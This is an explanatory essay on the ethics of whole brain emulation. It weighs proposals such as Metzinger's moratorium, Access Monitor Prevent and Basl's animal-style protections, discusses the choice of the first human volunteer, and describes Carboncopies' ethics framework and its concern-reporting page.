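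*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that the case for Metzinger's proposed ban rests on a category error. This objection is weaker for emulations than for other machines, because an emulation copies a brain that does suffer. A better objection starts from Metzinger's own worry that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it. If so, a strict ban could forbid the research that would justify lifting it. He can reply that scientists still have a great deal to learn from people and animals.

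He also hopes to find ways of preventing suffering in conscious machines. He thinks a system can't suffer unless it has, among other things, a conscious model of itself, so leaving out that model would prevent suffering. This wouldn't help the dying man, because an upload with no sense of self would hardly be him. A ban would also deny people like the dying man a chance to live, though they could have their brains preserved and wait.

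Bradley and Saad prefer delaying until the ethical problems are solved, rather than until a set date. But they also want creators to show that they haven't overlooked any serious wrong, including "alien harms" that humans can't undergo or even imagine. Nobody could prove that, so the delay might never end. The demand is more reasonable for a faithful upload, whose pains would mostly be familiar to humans, than for a damaged early emulation.

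Another proposal, Access Monitor Prevent, would allow only digital minds whose experiences we can work out. It would permit an emulation only if a series of small changes could in principle connect it to a normally functioning human. Each change could replace no more than a tenth of the system and would have to preserve how it works. Suppose the human's pain vanished at one of these steps. Engineers could then swap that part back and forth, and the pain would come and go without the person noticing. That seems very hard to believe, so the emulation's experiences must be much like the human's. Engineers would watch the emulation for the signs that accompany suffering in people, and keep it out of those states.

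This strategy suits emulation better than other kinds of AI, but it doesn't suit the emulations that cause the most concern. The dying man has Alzheimer's and depression, so a faithful copy of him would fail the test. The strategy's supporters suggest relaxing the test for people whose conditions we understand. He might then pass, but the change wouldn't help with draft emulations whose faults match no human condition. The strategy would also stop engineers from removing an emulated person's pain systems, because the result would no longer correspond to a normal human.

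The philosopher John Basl favours milder precautions. In *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, he argues that such research might wrong its subjects, depending on how researchers create and treat them. In Northeastern University's *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?*, he argues that machines about as sophisticated as mice or dogs should get the same protections as those animals. Laboratory animals still suffer a great deal under these protections, but review committees already exist, and one that had to approve every painful run would at least stop a laboratory from doing 50,000 overnight.

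### Who should go first?

Bradley and Saad imagine a company that emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys before it tries a human. Starting with simpler animals lets engineers make their early mistakes on minds that are less likely to suffer, or that may suffer in fewer ways. But animals can't consent, and a good mouse emulation won't show whether the method preserves a person's memories. The order makes most sense if engineers must emulate each species well, with few versions in distress, before moving on to the next. Monkeys are a doubtful last step before humans because they are probably similar enough to us to suffer badly.

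Feygin and colleagues would accept only informed volunteers aged 21 to 65 for the first human upload, and would exclude project staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured to agree. They take astronaut selection as one model and suggest a training period, partly to give volunteers time to change their minds. They want someone happy, benevolent and averse to conflict because they expect the first upload to become superintelligent.

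These rules would exclude the dying man, who is 74, and select healthy people in their prime. Scanning would kill them, because the only methods now in prospect destroy the brain. A laboratory could avoid killing a healthy volunteer by choosing someone like Alice, who is young and has a healthy brain in a dying body. But a dying person may feel they have no real choice, so they would need independent advice and a good alternative, such as hospice care or having their brain preserved.

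Choosing someone who dislikes conflict also has a drawback. The first upload will probably have more faults to report than any later one, so its makers need someone willing to complain about them.

### What Carboncopies promises

Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework* commits the foundation to developing emulation with attention to human dignity, scientific integrity and global equity. Its four themes are personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation believes researchers must settle, before the technology matures, who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing, and it wants oversight in place before anyone needs it.

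The summary on the foundation's website offers developers principles of safety review, transparency and accountability. It sets no limit on the number of trial runs and no rule for when developers may delete a draft. The foundation calls the framework a living document and invites public comment, so it could add such rules later.

Anyone can register an ethical concern on Carboncopies' *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* page, and the foundation promises that a member of its ethics team will review each one. An engineer worried that a draft emulation is in distress could report it there, but Carboncopies is a non-profit and has no power to make another laboratory pause the emulation.
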